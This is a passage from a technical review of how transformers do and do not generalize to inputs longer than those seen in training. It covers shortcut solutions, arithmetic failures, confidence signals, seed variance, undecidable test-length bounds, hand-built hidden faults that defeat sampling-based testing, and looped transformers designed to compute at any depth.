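| Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| an even mixture from 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| an even mixture from 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

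Leaving out the easy problems lowered performance far more than leaving out the hardest ones. A second model, which had first learned from worked solutions to easier problems, showed the same pattern. At difficulty 20, it scored 43 percent after training on the hardest problems alone, 85 percent with the full mixture and 79 percent with a mixture that stopped at 17. Training on only very easy problems also failed. The right mixture can therefore extend a learned procedure from difficulty 10 to 15, but these experiments don't show how much further the procedure could be extended.

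## Why failures on longer inputs go unnoticed, and whether testing can rule them out

High accuracy on problems somewhat harder than those in training doesn't show where a learned procedure stops working. If the model has learned a shortcut, developers will find it hard to predict that point or to notice when the model has passed it.

### How shortcuts break

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how transformers imitate automata, machines that read one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of states:

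qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here qₜ is the state after t symbols, σₜ is the t-th symbol and δ is the machine's rule. A network could use one layer per symbol. Liu and colleagues call any solution with far fewer layers a shortcut, so a shortcut can be correct. They proved that a network can simulate any automaton for T symbols with about log T layers by merging steps in pairs. A constant number of layers is enough for "solvable" automata, although the general proof needs enormously wide networks. Solvable automata can be broken down into counters that wrap around, like a clock, and memory cells that later symbols can overwrite. Tracking cups is solvable in this sense for four cups but not for five.

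Some shortcuts need very few layers. Suppose a robot moves left or right along a corridor, and a move into an end wall has no effect. A two-layer network can track the robot in a corridor of any length by finding the last time the robot was at a wall and adding up the moves since then. Liu and colleagues found attention heads in trained models that located the robot's last visit to a wall.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols with the correct state as a target after every symbol. For every automaton, including parity and five cups, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy. The targets at every position probably helped, as with Merrill and Sabharwal's cup-tracking models.

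The same models also failed on strings no longer than those in training when the share of ones changed. A shallow network can compute parity by counting the ones and then looking up whether the count is odd. About 96 percent of random 100-bit strings have between 40 and 60 ones, and fewer than one in a billion have 80 or more. The models trained on at most a million sequences, so they had almost no chance to learn whether 80 is odd or even. In the tests, accuracy fell as the share of ones moved away from one half, and it was lower for counts that were rare in training.

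Longer strings cause the same problem, since they contain larger counts. Accuracy on parity and brackets dropped sharply beyond the training length, while a recurrent network's accuracy stayed perfect. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped but did not solve the problem. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports even worse results for transformers trained only on the final answers to a modular counting task. At twice the longest training length, their accuracy was at or near chance for every modulus from 2 to 100.

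### Multiplication, then and now

*Faith and Fate* (2023) made multiplication a well-known example of such failures. It examined how models rely on surface patterns and how errors accumulate as calculations get larger. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), it found that GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit multiplications right but only 4 percent of four-digit ones. The task had not become much longer, since the school method needs 9 single-digit products for three-digit numbers and 16 for four-digit numbers.

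Newer models can handle longer inputs before they fail. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now solve over 90 percent of three-digit multiplications without reasoning, but that five-digit ones are still too hard for frontier models unless they write out steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) measured how much reasoning helps and counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

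| Model | Little or no reasoning | Maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |

These models are more than a year old, and many deployed systems would use a calculator for such calculations. But multiplication is in TC0, so fixed depth cannot explain why the models needed to write out their steps.

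Accuracy can also collapse without warning. Patil and colleagues asked seven older models to add up single-digit products, such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5, step by step. All seven solved every problem with up to 12 products, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30. On chains of dependent operations, GPT-4o mini went from 100 percent at four steps to zero at five, even though answers within 0.5 percent of the right one counted as correct. Patil and colleagues attribute the collapse on sums of products to a hard architectural limit. But constant-depth circuits can add long lists of small numbers, and these models were also writing out their work.

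Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily with length. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that AI systems are sometimes better at adding longer numbers than shorter ones, although all the models tested made many mistakes as problems grew. So a good result at one length doesn't guarantee one even at shorter lengths.

### Do wrong answers look wrong?

An error is less dangerous if the user can see it. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) describes models that visibly failed to copy strings longer than those in training, because they stopped too early, though what they had written was correct. Models trained to reverse strings also stopped early, and what they wrote was wrong. On a yes-or-no task such as parity, the user can't tell from the answer alone whether it is wrong.

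Wrong products can look plausible too. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small language models 16,991 multiplication problems. The wrong answers of one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by 1.1 percent on average, so a rough estimate would miss most of them. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent for random errors. Llama and Gemma models did not show this odd-even pattern.

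There is little direct evidence on whether a model's confidence falls on inputs longer than those in training. Most work on confidence concerns other kinds of error. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices by asking it factual questions and how confident it was in its answers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8 percent, and about 68 percent of its answers were both confident and wrong. Using stated confidence to choose between a right answer and a wrong one worked 47 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Stated confidence can therefore be useless, but the study does not show how it changes with input length.

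The probabilities that a model assigns to its own tokens are also hard to use for detecting failures. Their product falls as an answer gets longer, and *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) notes that this happens whether or not the answer is correct. The paper found that supervised training can make a model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, but this result doesn't show whether the improvement holds on longer inputs. Falling confidence also need not mean failure. Chiang and Cholak's hand-built parity transformer became less confident as strings got longer, but kept giving the right answer.

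Two other signals may help a little. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong responses from reasoning models tend to be longer than right ones, even well below the maximum length. But harder problems also need longer solutions, so a long response may only reflect a hard problem. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) found that attention outputs vary less from input to input as inputs get longer, as expected, since averages over more tokens vary less. Adding layer normalization after attention reduced this effect and improved accuracy on longer inputs in two retrieval tasks. A monitor could detect the reduced variation, but that would only show that an input is unusually long, and the answer could still be right.

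### Models that agree until the inputs get longer

Training scores don't reveal which models will fail on longer inputs. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) compares ten training runs on addition that differed only in their random starting weights. Some runs handled 100-digit numbers and others failed at 90 digits, although all ten had almost no training loss and perfect accuracy at the training lengths. Changing the order of the training data also changed the results on longer numbers, and a single run's accuracy on longer numbers rose and fell as training continued. When two runs that failed almost completely are excluded, over 90 percent of the errors at 100 digits were single-digit mistakes.

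Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, ran a similar experiment with hundreds of random seeds, training on up to 35 digits and testing on 40. At many model sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that mostly generalized and one that mostly failed. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error instead of counting exact answers. Few individual models were close to the average accuracy, so the average is misleading. One-layer models were perfect at the training lengths but never generalized. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) also found that accuracy was stable within the training range but varied widely between seeds beyond it, even though every run used identical data.

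*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* found that the choice of positional encoding also matters. Developers can choose the encoding, but they can't control which cluster a run will end up in. One response is to train several models and compare their answers on longer inputs. If the models disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models that learned the same shortcut may make the same mistakes.

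### How long would the test inputs have to be?

Developers might hope to calculate a test length N such that any model that is right on every input up to length N must also be right on all longer inputs. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) asked when this is possible. Their slides begin with a case where it is.

Suppose that an unknown automaton has two states and reads strings of a's and b's. These answers identify it completely:

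| String | Answer | What this settles |
|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | the starting state accepts |
| a | accept | a leaves the machine in the starting state |
| b | reject | b moves it to the other state, which rejects |
| ba | reject | a leaves it in the second state |
| bb | accept | b moves it back to the start |

The other two strings of length two, aa and ab, add nothing new. The machine accepts strings with an even number of b's, so its answer is now known even for a string of a million symbols. Testing only strings of up to one symbol would not be enough, because a machine that rejects every string containing a b gives the same answers on those strings and first differs on bb.

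This works because the number of states is known. By a standard result, two different automata with at most k states each disagree on some string of at most 2k − 2 symbols. For 60 states, the bound is 118 symbols. There are far too many strings of that length to test them all, but the length itself is modest.

For C-RASP, the counting language used earlier to predict length generalization, Yang and colleagues measure a program's size by the number of symbols in it. They ask for a length f(c) such that any two programs of size at most c that agree on every string up to that length agree on all strings. If f could be calculated, a learner could check all strings up to length f(c) and choose any program of size at most c that fits them.

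Programs with only one level of counting have such a bound, which grows roughly as T², where T is the size of the largest constant in the program. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) also proved a bound for a restricted kind of two-level program. The restriction excludes fixed constants such as the 4 in "at most 4 brackets open", so these programs cannot check brackets with a nesting limit. Yang and colleagues proved that without the restriction, no algorithm can calculate f, even for two-level programs.

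Their proof turns equations into programs. For example, to represent 3 × 2 = 6, a string can contain three x's, two y's and six z's in this pattern:

xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

The capital letters are extra symbols for checking. At each y, the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's. At each Y, the numbers of z's and Z's so far must be equal. A program that counts violations of these rules can therefore check multiplication, although C-RASP has no multiplication operation. Addition is easier to check. A longer string can contain one section for each equation, with more counts to check that each unknown has the same value throughout.

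For any equation in whole numbers, this gives a two-level program that accepts some string if the equation has a solution and rejects every string if it doesn't. If we could compute f, we could run the program on every string up to the length f gives. If it rejected all of them, it would be equivalent to a program that always rejects, and the equation would have no solution. This would let us decide whether any given equation has a solution, but Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no method can do this for all such equations.

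Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the equation

x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴

The smallest solution in positive whole numbers is x = 95,800, y = 217,519, z = 414,560 and w = 422,481. In the encoding above, a string representing it must contain w⁴ copies of some symbol, or about 3 × 10²². A program that checks for positive solutions would therefore reject every string anyone could ever test, as would a program that rejects everything.

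The result also applies to transformers with two or more layers that use fixed precision everywhere except in the sums inside attention. It means that no algorithm, even with full access to the model, can determine for every such transformer whether it accepts at least one string, so reading the weights cannot always replace testing.

If a transformer also rounds inside attention, it can count only up to some threshold, and a safe test length can be calculated. It is exponential in the size of the model, however. Yang and colleagues give the example of a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision that accepts a string only if

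number of a's ≥ 2ᵖ

With 16 bits, this model rejects every string shorter than 65,536 symbols, and with 32 bits, every string shorter than about 4.3 billion. Tests below these lengths cannot distinguish it from a model that always rejects. The researchers also proved that the required length is at most exponential. They rewrote "at least c a's" as a chain of c statements that another a came earlier. If a formula made of such statements accepts at least one string, it accepts one whose length is polynomial in the formula's size.

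A developer who tests a model up to some length can't be certain how it will behave on longer inputs, unless something else limits what the model could be computing. Yang and colleagues suggest that length generalization fails in practice partly because it can require impractically long training strings. That may be true for some tasks, but the proofs use programs designed to behave alike until inputs are very long. Trained models often fail just beyond the training range, where a slightly longer test would reveal the failure. Ordinary tests can therefore still be useful, even though the theorems rule out a general guarantee.

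### Testing at a single length

Even at a fixed length, sampling can miss errors. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, considered circuits that check whether a proposed sum of two n-bit numbers is right. A correct checker needs only two threshold gates, each of which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a fixed value. A circuit with a third gate can have a hidden fault, such as accepting any answer when the first number is 1011001110. There is one such faulty circuit for each of the 2ⁿ possible first numbers, and a test can expose only the one that matches its own first number. Ruling them all out takes at least 1,024 tests for 10-bit numbers and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64-bit numbers.

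They proved a similar result for a type of transformer with hard attention that averages over ties. One more attention head and six more entries in each vector are enough to allow hidden faults of this kind. Far fewer tests can show that the error rate is below, say, 1 percent, but 1 percent of all 30-bit inputs is more than 10 million.

These faults were built by hand, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for faults that arise in training. They trained 150 transformers at each of three lengths to recognize correct sums, with intermediate results as extra targets. They then took the models that had passed two large checks without an error and tested them on pairs of numbers held out from training.

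| Bits per number | Models with errors, out of 150 | Median errors in those models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 44 | 15.5 |

At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models made an error on the same held-out input. Ten well-chosen tests could therefore expose all ten models, but choosing them would require already knowing where the errors were. With random sampling, a 95 percent chance of exposing all ten requires 3,010,601 tests, or about 96 percent of the held-out set. Concentrating tests on wrong sums with an error in one of the three highest bits helped, but at 12 bits this missed one faulty model.

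The lack of overlap supports comparing models to find errors. Since the ten faulty models never made the same mistake, any two of the 150 models would have disagreed wherever either was wrong. At 12 bits, 40 of the 44 faulty models shared no errors with one another. But all these tests used inputs of the training length. On longer inputs, models that learned the same shortcut could share many more errors.

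### Building a model that cannot depend on length

Another approach is to restrict the model so that it has to use the same small step everywhere. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, designed a transformer with 280 parameters that evaluates logical formulas of any length. It runs a single layer repeatedly. In each round, it counts opening and closing brackets to find the most deeply nested parts, works out their values from a small table, and writes the results back:

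((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)) → (1 AND 1) → 1

Attention can only connect symbols within the same innermost pair of brackets, so distant parts of the formula cannot interfere. The model stops when no brackets remain, so a formula nested d levels deep takes d rounds and the constant-depth limit doesn't apply.

Ito and colleagues proved that hand-chosen weights always give the right answer, then trained the same design from random weights on formulas nested only one or two levels deep. Nine of ten runs converged, and those models made no errors on any test up to depth 30, with formulas of up to 7,441 tokens. Versions for modular arithmetic and for operations on lists of digits also made no errors. Ordinary looped transformers that had learned the training depths scored only 50 to 61 percent on logical formulas at depth 3, where guessing gives 50 percent.

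This design also makes testing much more informative, because there are only ten possible innermost formulas: four with AND, four with OR and two with NOT. If the model handles all ten correctly and its bracket counting is exact, it must be right at every depth. The proof covers the hand-chosen weights. The trained models sometimes had different attention weights, but they are small enough for a person to inspect.

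The guarantee applies only to a limited set of problems. Every formula must have complete brackets, which show the model exactly what to calculate next. Each operation can take at most three inputs, and the design does not directly support long addition with carries. Ordinary language has no such brackets, so the method does not solve the problem for a general language model.

Liu and colleagues used a less restrictive remedy. They trained transformers to write out each state and biased attention towards recent tokens. These models remained perfectly accurate on parity and bracket strings longer than those in training, but other experiments have shown that chains of thought can also fail beyond the training length.

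### Tests based on theory

Theory can also help choose which inputs to test. Liu and colleagues' results on parity suggest varying the number of ones as well as the length, to include counts that were rare in training. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* suggests using long, repetitive strings that have very short descriptions, such as a string of 65,536 a's. If test strings are measured by their shortest description of this kind, the required length for transformers that round inside attention falls from exponential to polynomial. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* similarly concludes that a few long strings can be more useful than many short ones. Choosing inputs this way makes testing more efficient but still incomplete, because the number of examples required can still be exponential in the size of the program.

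*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) tries to predict whether a trained model will fail on longer inputs before it is tested on them. It calculates whether an attention pattern based only on position, fitted at the training lengths, would still pick out the right positions at longer lengths. Across 35 combinations of task and positional encoding, the resulting score perfectly separated the 6 that generalized from the 29 that did not. However, the models were tiny, trained on inputs of at most 20 tokens, and counted as generalizing if they scored at least 50 percent. The calculation also requires knowing which positions the model should attend to, which is rarely possible for a task in ordinary language.
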